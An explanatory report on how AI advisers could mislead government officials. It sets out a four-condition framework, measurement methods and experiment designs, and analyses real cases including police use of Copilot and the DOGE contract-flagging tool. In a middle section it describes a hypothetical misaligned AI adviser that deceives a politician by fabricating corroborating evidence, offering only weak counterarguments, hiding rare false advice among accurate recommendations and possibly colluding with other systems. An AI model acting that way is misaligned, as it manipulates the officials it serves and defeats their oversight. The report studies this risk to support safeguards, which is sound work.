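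Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also increased the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points. The added paragraphs increased that feeling much more, from an average of 4.14 when people did the work to 5.43 after the paragraph on dependency or assessability and 5.36 after the one on contestability. Trust fell below its level in the version without AI.

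The experiment measured how people feel after reading about a risk, not whether the risk exists. The three paragraphs had almost identical effects, so there is little reason to think that citizens distinguish between the difficulties. A paragraph about an unrelated drawback of AI, such as its cost, might have had a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this. The paper also gives 45.4% both as the share of people in the version without AI who wanted more AI in government and as the share who felt a loss of control. One of these may be a mistake, so the averages are safer evidence.

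In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, Sandri and Novelli also centre their principal–agent analysis on assessability, and they extend that analysis from public administration to elections and public debate. They argue that AI mostly amplifies problems democracies already have.

*New development* (2026), an article in the journal *Public Money and Management*, instead distinguishes three points at which delegation takes place. A user delegates to an AI system, a senior official delegates to a junior one who uses AI, and a government delegates the development of AI to a private company. At each point, the result can differ from what the delegator wanted. This division includes cases that the four conditions can miss. For example, a minister may never use AI but depend on a civil servant who does, and may not know that a model chose the options in the briefing paper.

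The four conditions can apply at each of these points. For example, the company knows more than the ministry about how it trained the model, and the civil servant knows more than the minister about which parts of the paper the model wrote. A ministry could therefore combine the two analyses by finding the points where it delegates and then assessing the four conditions at each.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, for a different list of four problems with AI systems that carry out tasks: information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation to further agents. Information asymmetry corresponds to the information advantage, but it also includes the difficulty of finding out afterwards whether the agent did its work well, which is part of verification. Loyalty corresponds to the absence of a conflict of objective.

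Authority seems to matter less when an adviser cannot act, but a vague request still gives the adviser some. An official who asks for "the best flood budget" leaves it to decide whether "best" means the fewest deaths or the least damage. Delegation matters when a system passes parts of a task to other models, because the official may not know which model produced a given figure. Kolt's list does not include dependence, perhaps because a system that acts directly does not need an official to follow its advice.

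The law requires a human agent to disclose important facts that they know or should know. Kolt notes that it is unclear how to apply this duty to an AI system, since researchers cannot yet reliably determine what a model knows. He finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue their own interests, but argues that systems built by profit-making companies do not automatically give users the undivided loyalty the law expects. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that agency law treats each relationship as one between a principal and an agent. A model's behaviour, however, depends on those who train it, host it, build tools for it and use it, so it may not be loyal to any single party.

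Graves, who studies intelligence at The Citadel, an American military college, proposes a test for when an AI system becomes a counterintelligence concern. The system must have trusted access to information, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what the institution sees or believes, and its process must be hard to inspect. She classes an invented fact as an accuracy problem instead, and a software weakness as a cybersecurity problem. Her test is likely to apply soon. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director said AI "co-workers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgements within a couple of years.

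The test resembles the four conditions with the conflict of objective left out. Leaving it out makes sense for counterintelligence, whose task is to discover whether a trusted insider has another loyalty. An agency that waited for proof of a conflict would start looking too late. But many harmless systems would also meet the test, and Graves accepts that most anomalies an investigator finds would have innocent explanations.

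### A trusted and misaligned adviser

In the extreme case, all four conditions are strong at once and affect many officials. Graves gives a smaller-scale human precedent in Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union for decades while serving in MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Philby rose to head the section that dealt with Soviet spies. He knew what his colleagues suspected, influenced how they understood the evidence and concealed his loyalty to the government they were investigating.

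An AI adviser might acquire a hostile aim because someone tampered with its training or because the training failed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a six-premise argument that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Part of the concern is that an AI much more intelligent than people, and with the wrong objectives, would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over them, because power is useful for almost any goal. The premises of such an argument can be much less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each of six premises were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be about 26%.

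Such an AI would gain influence by giving advice, even without direct control over anything. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, describes a politician whose AI adviser falsely claims that a longtime human aide is undermining him. A think-tank report, emails from voters and the chief of staff's remarks all seem to support the claim, but each traces back in some way to the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI gives him only the weakest arguments.

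In the essay, the politician believes the AI because its earlier advice was surprising and correct, and because he once ignored a warning that proved right. The AI does not need to be unusually eloquent. Officials would also have a practical reason to trust it, since questioning every recommendation would make them slower than rivals who did not.

Such an adviser could be accurate nearly all the time. If only one of its 1,000 recommendations were false, a ministry that checked a random 5% of them would have a 95% chance of missing it. The adviser's measured accuracy would be excellent, so the politician would have good reason to give its next recommendation a high weight. In the model, the tilt would be zero for 999 decisions and very large for the one that mattered, so the average tilt would be almost uninformative.

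The essay assumes AI systems that are better than people at every job that can be done remotely and that are trying to make officials believe particular falsehoods. It also assumes that different systems may cooperate and that nobody has introduced safeguards. Even then, according to the essay, the systems would probably not convince people of obvious absurdities such as 1 + 1 = 3.

Sceptics reply that governments have long had advisers with different aims. Technical specialists often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and ministers often trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. Courts, elections, journalists and rival advisers correct many mistakes. On this view, AI advice would become catastrophic only if officials could no longer understand their decisions, even with help from critics of the advice, and so had to defer on almost everything. Sceptics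 also doubt that one AI would be far more capable than all the others, so they think one system might expose another's false claims.

Those who worry about the extreme case answer that a human specialist usually influences a few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. One AI model could advise thousands of officials and also summarise the documents they use to judge its advice. The shared errors described earlier give some reason to doubt that rival models would expose one another, but those errors were mistakes on test questions and do not show that models would cooperate in a deception. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether officials will keep sources of information and expertise that do not rely on the same AI systems.

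Some danger would remain even without the hostile aim. A very persuasive adviser whose goals matched its users' goals could still be wrong about a moral question, such as how much the present generation owes to future ones. No later event would reveal the mistake, and a government that relied on the adviser might write its answer into laws that are hard to reverse.

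## Measuring each condition separately in one study

A ministry can measure an AI adviser's information advantage by comparing Brier scores, officials' dependence on the adviser by calculating the weight of advice, their verification of its advice by seeding errors, and conflict of objective by using paired prompts. But a change in one condition can alter the measure of another, so four separate measurements may not show why officials followed bad advice.

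### How the measures affect one another

An official may follow an AI adviser because it has more information than he does, because he cannot check its advice, or out of habit. The weight of advice could be 0.75 in all three cases, but each should get a different response. The ministry could accept his reliance if the AI has more information, give him sources if he cannot check the advice, and make him practise deciding alone if he follows it out of habit.

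The Los Angeles chatbot trial gives some evidence that caseworkers agreed with suggestions out of habit. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots. The correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and caseworkers' estimates of it was only 0.04. Caseworkers who had agreed more often in the past were also more likely to agree with the next suggestion. This may show a habit forming, or some people may have been more inclined to agree from the start.

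A low rate of detected errors is just as ambiguous, because it can result from few errors or from poor checking. Suppose two departments each find 2 errors in 100 AI briefings. The first department's briefings contain 4 errors and its checkers find half of them, while the second's contain 20 and its checkers find a tenth. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to plant errors in the briefings and count how many the checkers catch.

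People may rarely check AI output because they gain little from doing so, not because checking is difficult. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers decide how carefully to check AI output by weighing the effort against their personal gain. In the model, a small reward for checking leads more workers to check, with no change in their ability.

An official who agrees with an AI adviser may depend on its advice or may already want the same thing. If the AI recommends £1.2 billion for flood defences and a minister agrees, he may have copied the figure or wanted it all along. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied what happens when AI recommendations match or contradict the professional judgement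 of street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public. They tested automation bias against confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already thinks. An official with a strong confirmation bias could agree with most of the advice he follows without depending on any of it.

Even real agreement about a decision doesn't prove that an adviser and a ministry have the same aims. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* built three advisers from each participant's values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one only the reasons. Two advisers might both recommend moving homes, one to save lives and the other to free the land for a marina. A ministry that counted only matching decisions could not tell them apart, even though their advice would differ in a town where nobody wants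 a marina.

The information advantage can also look like a conflict of objective. If a model recommends more money for one town than a neutral panel does, the model may be biased towards the town or may have used data from a survey that the panel has not seen. The panel therefore needs the same facts as the model. Dependence can inflate the measured information advantage, because officials who lose skill through long use of an adviser will forecast less well on their own. This widens the gap between their forecasts and the adviser's, even if the adviser has not improved.

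### Separating reliance from discrimination

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish between two errors, which are following advice too often or too rarely and following it in the wrong cases. They define a person's reliance level as the share of AI recommendations they follow when the AI disagrees with their first judgement.

The method compares the person's score with two ideal scores. The first is the score a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would get by following either the AI or the person's own judgment in each case, whichever is more likely to be right. The second is the best score that decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person does. The first ideal score minus the second is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. The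 second ideal score minus the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

Suppose an official and an AI adviser disagree about 100 flood walls, and each wall either needs repair this year or does not. In 60 cases the answer depends mostly on river records, and the AI is right 80% of the time. In the other 40 it depends on local knowledge, and the official is right 80% of the time. Always following the AI would give an expected 48 + 8 = 56 correct decisions, and never following it would give 12 + 32 = 44. The best policy is to follow the AI only on the 60 river cases, which would give 48 + 32 = 80.

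| Official | Follows AI on river cases | Follows AI on local cases | Expected correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 51.2 | 0 | 28.8 |
| Ella | 12 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 51.2 | 28.8 | 0 |

Dev follows the AI in the right number of cases, but chooses them at random. Ella follows it only where it is likely to be right, but does so far too rarely. Both would have done better by always following the AI. Telling Ella that the AI is often right might help her, but Dev needs help recognising which cases depend on river records.

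Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two judgements rather than using the better one alone. Here that gain is 80 − 56 = 24 decisions, so Dev's discrimination loss and Ella's reliance loss are both 1.2. Dividing by this gain lets researchers compare tasks with different scoring.

Measuring the conditions separately can overturn a study's interpretation of its results. In an earlier experiment with questions from a law school admission test, researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but that this lowered their performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

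*Beyond AI advice* makes a similar separation using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. Across ten datasets, when AI advice contradicted people's first judgement, they adopted it in an average of 34% of cases where it was correct and 20% where it was wrong. Applying the usual formulas to these two averages gives a discrimination score of about 0.43, where 0 means that people cannot tell good advice from bad, and a response bias of about 0.63, where a positive number means a tendency to reject advice.

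The AI gave correct contrary advice in about 21% of cases and wrong contrary advice in about 13%. Out of every 100 cases, people were right in about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements (0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13). They would have been right in 21 if they had always switched to the AI's answer. Like Dev and Ella, they lost more than they gained by judging the advice for themselves, at least on average across these tasks.

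Other work in the same tradition measures the value of advice before anyone uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of an AI's output as how much it would reduce expected loss if a person used it in the best possible way, and notes that real people may misread it or give it the wrong weight. The output's value to an official depends on how much it adds to what he already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested this in an online experiment and found that people's decisions improved more when the AI model had more information that they lacked.

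Guo and colleagues' method requires a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, but a minister can choose a figure between £800 million and £1.2 billion. The method also doesn't distinguish misjudging the AI's ability from misjudging one's own. Discrimination loss could rise because the AI's advice is slanted, the official has no sources to check it against, or the official is tired. Researchers have to vary these causes to find out which is responsible.

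### A factorial experiment for officials

A factorial experiment varies several factors at once and tests every combination of them. Two settings for each of the four conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, called cells. Researchers assign officials to cells at random, so that the groups differ on average only in the settings.

Suppose each official has to divide £100 million among ten towns. Each town needs £10 million, but the officials don't know this. The researchers measure harm as the amount an official moves from the five poorest towns to the five richest.

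| Condition | Safer setting | Riskier setting |
|---|---|---|
| Information advantage | Briefing pack contains all the records the model used | Briefing pack contains a two-page summary |
| Dependence | Official writes down an allocation before seeing the advice | Official sees the advice together with the pack |
| Verification | An hour after the advice arrives, with new surveys and an engineer to call | Ten minutes after the advice arrives, with no other sources |
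| Conflict of objective | Model's errors favour no group | Model's errors favour the richest towns |

The settings must be designed carefully because changing one factor can easily change another. A full briefing pack makes checking easier, so the surveys in the verification setting must contain evidence missing from the pack. Every official should also have the same amount of time to read the pack before they see the advice or make the final decision. If officials with less time to check also had less time to read, the experiment would vary their knowledge as well.

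Writing down a first judgement encourages independence but does not guarantee it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Researchers should therefore measure how much asking for a first judgement changes dependence on the AI, instead of assuming that it works.

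Researchers cannot calculate the weight of advice for officials who never recorded a first judgement. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) notes that when recommendations come before any initial choice, an employer can take days or even months to identify which employees rely on them most. An experiment can still estimate average dependence by giving different officials different advice about the same town. Suppose officials advised by the model to spend £12 million on a town give it £11.2 million on average, and those advised to spend £8 million give it £8.8 million. The £4 million difference in advice changed the average decision by £2.4 million, so the average dependence is 0.6.

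As in the earlier example of ten towns, the tilted model recommends £2 million too much for each of the five richest towns and £2 million too little for each of the five poorest. The untilted model makes errors of the same size, but in towns drawn at random for each official. If the untilted model made no errors, the experiment would compare a biased adviser with a perfect one and could not separate the effect of bias from the effect of inaccuracy.

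Instructions can also change more than researchers intend. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that secretly promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% of people chose a promoted book. When they also told it to hide its intent, 40.7% did. The added instruction made the promotion harder to notice but also less effective. An experiment on officials could avoid this problem by fixing the model's figures in advance, as Gosciak and colleagues did with their chatbot's suggestions. But officials then could not question the model freely, as they can at work.

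### Finding a harm that needs all four conditions

Suppose harm occurs only when all four conditions are at their riskier setting. If officials in that cell move £8 million from poor towns to rich ones, and officials in the other 15 cells move nothing, the usual analysis will show very little harm.

Researchers normally estimate the effect of one factor by comparing the average of the eight cells where it is high with the average of the eight where it is low. In this example, the averages are H/8 and 0, so the estimated effect of each condition is H/8, or £1 million. Estimating interactions does not solve the problem. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines every factorial effect, including every interaction, as the average of one half of the cells minus the average of the other half. The harmful cell is always in one half with seven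 harmless ones, so all 15 effects equal H/8.

Researchers should therefore decide in advance to compare the harmful cell directly with the average of the other 15. This estimates H itself, which is eight times as large as the effect a standard contrast estimates. The estimate is less precise than a standard contrast because it relies heavily on one cell, but with equal numbers in every cell, it needs only one-fifteenth as many officials for the same chance of detecting the harm.

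Suppose the amount that officials move has a standard deviation of £16 million within each cell. To have an 80% chance of detecting the £8 million harm at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 540 officials for the direct comparison and about 8,000 for a standard contrast. Few ministries could recruit 8,000 officials for an experiment.

The direct comparison shows that the combination is harmful, but not that each condition is necessary. To test that, researchers compare the harmful cell with each of the four cells that differ from it in one condition. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) uses the term "conditional effect" for the effect of one factor when the others are held fixed. If the harm disappears in all four of those cells, including the one where officials can check the advice, then all four conditions are necessary in this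 task.

Each of these comparisons would need about 63 officials per cell, or about 1,000 across all 16 cells. A ministry with fewer officials could run only the five relevant cells, with about 315 officials, but would learn nothing about combinations of one or two conditions. It would need more officials to have an 80% chance of detecting all four conditional effects together.

The harm will probably occur in more than one cell. Recording a first judgement may only halve an official's dependence, so officials might still move £4 million in the cell where only dependence is at its safer setting. The standard contrasts for the other three conditions would then each rise from £1 million to £1.5 million, but the one for dependence would fall to £0.5 million. The result of the direct comparison would still be about £7.7 million. Because researchers don't know in advance how the harm will be spread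 across the cells, they have reason to plan the direct comparison before they collect data.

### Debriefing and simulated decisions

The experiment gives some officials biased advice, so researchers must tell them about the bias afterwards. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a city budget experiment in which participants learned about the bias at the end and could then withdraw. None did, which shows that they accepted the procedure but not that the explanation undid the model's influence.

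Salvi and colleagues tested the second question more directly. In each group, 30% to 39% of people first chose to keep their e-book instead of taking a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books the chatbot had promoted, the share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. Some may have liked it, and nobody could exchange it for another, so the result does not show how many would have chosen a different book.

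A good debriefing would tell officials which figures were tilted, show them untilted advice and ask them to divide the money again. If their new allocations still favoured rich towns more than those of officials who never saw the tilted advice, the researchers would know that the debriefing had not worked. They could check again a month later, since people sometimes remember a claim but forget that somebody corrected it.

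The researchers could instead avoid deception by telling all the officials beforehand that some advisers in the experiment are biased. Warned officials may be more careful, but the experiment could probably still detect the influence of the bias. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 55.5% of people still chose a promoted book after a warning and with a "Sponsored" label beside it, and the reduction from 61.2% was not statistically significant. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without changing its effect on them. However, officials may respond to warnings differently from shoppers.

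Low stakes are a harder problem. An official who misallocates imaginary money harms nobody and won't be questioned by journalists. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers reward participants, argues that well-designed incentives can make decisions in a study more like real ones. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split £97 with a charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. According to the paper's title, people preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money.

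That experiment also shows why making a first judgement should be a separate factor. Participants who received advice stated a preference beforehand, while those in the control group made only a final decision. If stating a preference makes people stick to it, the comparison could understate the influence of the advice.

Officials may also behave differently from the people researchers usually recruit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices. The task can be unrealistic too. A real chatbot for the Los Angeles caseworkers scored 85% on multiple-choice questions, but 76% on open-ended versions of a subset of them. An afternoon's experiment cannot reproduce habits that an official develops over two years.

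### Experiments that vary more than one condition

No published experiment appears to vary all four conditions. Several vary two factors, but often only one of them matches a condition in this analysis.

The City Manager Game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* comes closest to measuring each condition separately. Its 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice and then made a final forecast. The researchers varied whether the advice seemed to come from an organisation's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice. Some never tried, and others tried and failed. When participants had advice from both AI systems, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight in their final one. The researchers also sometimes shifted one adviser's figure to offset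 the other's error. The game therefore partly covers dependence and access to a second source, but it does not represent a conflict of objective because the shift was meant to make final forecasts more accurate.

Fisher and colleagues come closest to measuring conflict separately. They assigned 299 Americans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 and recorded each participant's initial city budget before the advice. Democrats who talked to the conservative version lowered their education allocation by 5.7% on average and raised their veterans allocation by 5.5%. Participants who noticed the bias were no less influenced by it. Those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less influenced, but the researchers did not randomly assign this knowledge. They also did not vary access to other sources. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so these effect sizes may be out of date.

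*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI. It varied whether the AI gave only an overall opinion or also gave separate opinions based on the photographs and the written details, and whether it explained itself. Both factors may help people check advice, but neither gives the AI a different aim. *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026), a survey experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, varies management style and how AI is described to officials, which may affect how much they depend on it.

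A government agency can run a crossed experiment on its real work. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which randomly assigned analysts to receive their case lists from managers or from an algorithm. Separately, it randomly gave some cases a suggested completion date. The algorithm's lists lowered the on-time completion rate by 5 percentage points, and the suggested dates raised it by about 4. The study did not test the conditions that make AI advice risky, but the same design could vary first judgements and access to sources. No agency should deliberately introduce a harmful tilt into advice on real cases, so that factor has to be tested in a simulation.

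### Records for a working department

A department that cannot run an experiment can still learn a lot from its records if it decides in advance what to keep. The British defence ministry could not begin such an analysis because it has no central record of AI use in policy documents.

| Record | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official's first judgement, with the time | How far the decision moved after the advice | The official might have changed his mind anyway |
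| Prompt, model version, output and retrieved documents | What information the adviser used, and whether paired prompts reveal a tilt | The supplier may withdraw the old model |
| Successive drafts | Which AI figures and options survived | A surviving figure may have been the official's own choice |
| Who checked what, with which sources and for how long | How much of the advice staff checked | Needs seeded errors to show how well they checked |
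| Final decision and later outcome | Accuracy, and who gained from the errors | Nobody sees what the rejected option would have done |

Changes to the AI system that officials did not choose are especially useful for measuring dependence. Suppose a supplier updates its model overnight, and the average repair grant it recommends rises from £20,000 to £24,000. If officials' average award rises from £19,000 to £21,000 the same week, dependence is about £2,000/£4,000 = 0.5. This estimate is valid only if the applications did not change at the same time. A day when the system fails can show what officials do without it, unless they postpone difficult cases until it returns.

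Outcomes can reveal information that officials failed to use. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compares the best decisions possible using only the officials' judgements with the best possible after adding another source of information. For example, suppose officials expected 200 repair contracts to finish on time, but an AI adviser had flagged 50 of them as doubtful. If 40% of the flagged contracts and 10% of the others finished late, the flags contained information missing from the officials' judgements. The records would not show whether officials distrusted the flags or never read them.

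Historical records provide the weakest evidence about conflict of objective. If a model's advice led to more spending in rich towns, the reason may be that those towns had more valuable defences to repair, or that officials asked the model about them more often. The department can test whether the model favours rich towns by rerunning saved prompts with the towns' names swapped, but it should do so while the supplier still offers the same version of the model.

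Keeping records can also change behaviour. Officials who know their managers will see how often they reject the AI's advice may accept more of it, or reject some to look independent. A department could reduce this problem by letting only researchers see individual records and giving managers averages for whole teams.

### What a combined risk score hides

A ministry with four measurements for each AI tool may want to combine them into one number. The simplest method is to rate each condition from 0 to 1 and take the average. A tool with a large information advantage, a strong tilt and advice that no one can check, each rated 1, would then score 0.75 even if its dependence rating were 0 because no decision depended on it.

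Multiplying the conditions avoids that mistake but can still hide changes in them. In the model described earlier, the expected loss from a given tilt is proportional to the chance that checks fail times the square of the weight officials give the advice. Suppose in one year checks fail 80% of the time and the weight is 0.5, which gives 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20. The next year, the ministry hires more checkers, so checks fail only 25% of the time, but the weight rises to 0.9. The score stays about the same, at 0.25 × 0.9² ≈ 0.20.

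The ministry is nevertheless much more vulnerable, because its officials now rely heavily on the advice and only the checkers protect them. If it dismissed the new checkers to save money, the score would rise to 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65, more than three times as high. A minister who saw only the unchanged total might think the checkers had made no difference and cut them first.

A combined score also depends on weights that somebody has to choose. If a department gives verification twice the weight of dependence, hiring checkers will improve its score more than teaching officials to form their own view, even if the teaching would prevent more harm. A supplier could improve its score by publishing longer lists of sources, even if nobody had time to read them.

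A single combined score can still help a ministry that has 300 AI tools and enough auditors to inspect 20, because a rough ranking is better than choosing at random. The auditors would then need the four separate measurements, with their margins of error, to decide whether a tool needs better checks, a different supplier or officials who write down their own view before seeing the AI's advice.

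## Government cases examined against the four conditions

In an experiment, researchers know what the AI adviser recommended and can estimate what officials would have done without it. For a real decision, they have to reconstruct both from letters, leaks and official inquiries. The table applies the four conditions to five cases. "Unclear" means that the evidence discussed below doesn't show whether the case meets the condition.

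| Case | Information advantage | Dependence | Independent verification | Conflict of objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police and a football ban | None on the invented match | Possible | Easy, but done too late | Unclear |
| US Veterans Affairs contracts | Speed only | Unclear | Easy for prices, hard for need | Suspected |
| Deloitte's report in Australia | Unclear | Unclear | Easy for references | Unclear |
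| Consult and the British water review | Speed | Unclear | Partial | No sign of one |
| German digital minister's chatbot use | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### West Midlands Police and the football ban

A safety advisory group convened by Birmingham's city council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from the club's 6 November 2025 match against Aston Villa in the city. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, and some of the force's evidence came from Microsoft's Copilot.

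Two official documents give most of the detail. One is the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs. The other is a letter setting out the preliminary findings of Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke 2026, in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). Together they establish this order of events.

| October 2025 | Event |
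|---|---|
| 1 | The force asks Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024 |
| 7 | An officer briefs the safety group orally, with no serious inaccuracy |
| 8 | The force's commander recommends that the group review whether away fans should attend |
| 9 | The group's chair asks for a clearer reason for having no away fans |
| 10 | The commander replies with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
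| 16 | The group hears another oral briefing, without those claims, and excludes the fans |
| 24 | The group reconsiders, using a written report that mentions a match that never happened |

The invented match was against West Ham United, supposedly in November 2023. The claim can't have caused the original ban, because it first reached the group eight days later. However, the chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration" on 24 October, and the fans stayed excluded, so the report may have helped keep the ban in place.

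The AI-sourced claims about Amsterdam probably mattered more. They reached the chair before the ban, and the force's view of events there was the "tipping point" for its recommendation. But the chair's question on 9 October shows that the force already preferred to have no away fans. The AI search could have shaped that preference or only supplied arguments for it afterwards, depending on when the search took place and what the commanders thought at the time.

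The officer who spoke to the Dutch police took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away, so the best record of the force's earlier thinking no longer exists. The force had other reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves, so it might have recommended a ban even without Copilot.

AI did not cause every error. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October. One was the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match. Dutch commanders told his inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". The police report also described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police said the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi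 supporter.

Copilot had no information advantage over the police on the match, which never took place. The police had also already reviewed official Dutch reports that contradicted several of their own claims about Amsterdam. The safety group knew less than the police and had little basis for challenging them. The important information advantage was therefore held by one human body over another, and the AI's errors reached the safety group with the authority of a police assessment.

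Anyone could have checked the match against a fixture list in a minute. Some of the material in the report never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare it. A newspaper exposed several of the claims by asking the Dutch police about them.

Tracing the invented match to AI was much harder. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs in December and again in January that it had not come from AI, then corrected this on 12 January 2026. According to the Home Affairs Committee, staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not initially told him. Cooke's team had collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, one of whom blamed "an AI hallucination".

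In September 2025, an assistant chief constable told an ethics panel that the force already had a policy on permitted uses of Copilot, according to minutes reported by The JC, a British Jewish newspaper. He said the force was still working out what training its staff needed.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment, but that finding is about people and doesn't show that Copilot was biased towards a ban. A question worded to find evidence against the fans might have drawn a sycophantic answer, or Copilot might invent matches for any club. Investigators could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the original search many times with different clubs' names. Outsiders can't easily do this because the MPs saw the evidence about the search in confidence.

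The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced in August that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford and four others. It alleges that one staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. It also said that the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban" the fans, but the group first made that decision on 16 October.

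### Veterans Affairs contracts in the United States

In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), did part of this work at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. He started on 17 March and the next day wrote an AI tool that labelled contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them.

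ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the tool's code and its list of more than 2,000 flagged contracts. The tool gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract. The model extracted details such as the contract's value, then judged whether the contract directly supported patient care or whether the department's own staff could do the work.

The model made many errors. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged the department's internet service as too remote from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, even though it had found none of the details it was looking for.

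The model's only clear advantage was speed. The department said it was reviewing 76,000 contracts, more than anyone could read in a month. But the staff who managed each contract had far more information about it than the model, which was given only the first few pages and nothing about how the hospitals worked.

Some of the model's output was easy to check. Public databases list the value of federal contracts, so anyone could have corrected the $34 million figures, and Lavingia says staff did. Judging whether the department could do the work itself is much harder. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told ProPublica that this judgment requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and available staff. The model flagged more than 500 contracts as work the department could do itself, during a hiring freeze.

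Lavingia and the department both say that people reviewed contracts before cancelling them. Some staff said that in earlier rounds of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, they could not see who made the final decision and had only a few hours to defend a contract. An internal email limited each defence to 255 characters. Because these accounts concern earlier rounds, they don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the AI's list.

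Outsiders can infer little from the number of cancellations about how much the department depended on the AI. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, and officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total. If they had chosen 600 of the 76,000 at random, about 16 of the 2,000 flagged contracts would have been among them, only slightly fewer than the two dozen known cases. The department could have cancelled anywhere from about 1% of the flagged contracts, if the known cases are the only ones, to about 30%, if all 600 came from the AI's list.

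Even 30% wouldn't prove that the decisions depended on the tool, since officials might have picked the same contracts themselves. A better test would compare flagged contracts with similar ones that narrowly missed being flagged. Researchers would need the department's full list of cancellations to do this. Members of Congress requested that list without success, and two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate. GAO has examined how DOGE estimated its savings, which is a different question from how officials chose the contracts.

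This case comes closest to showing a conflict of objective. Lavingia added instructions to the prompt to correct earlier mistakes, and ProPublica found that they all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Correcting for missed contracts but not for wrongly flagged ones would push the tool towards cancelling too much, whatever its original accuracy. The tool's inflated prices would also have exaggerated the savings.

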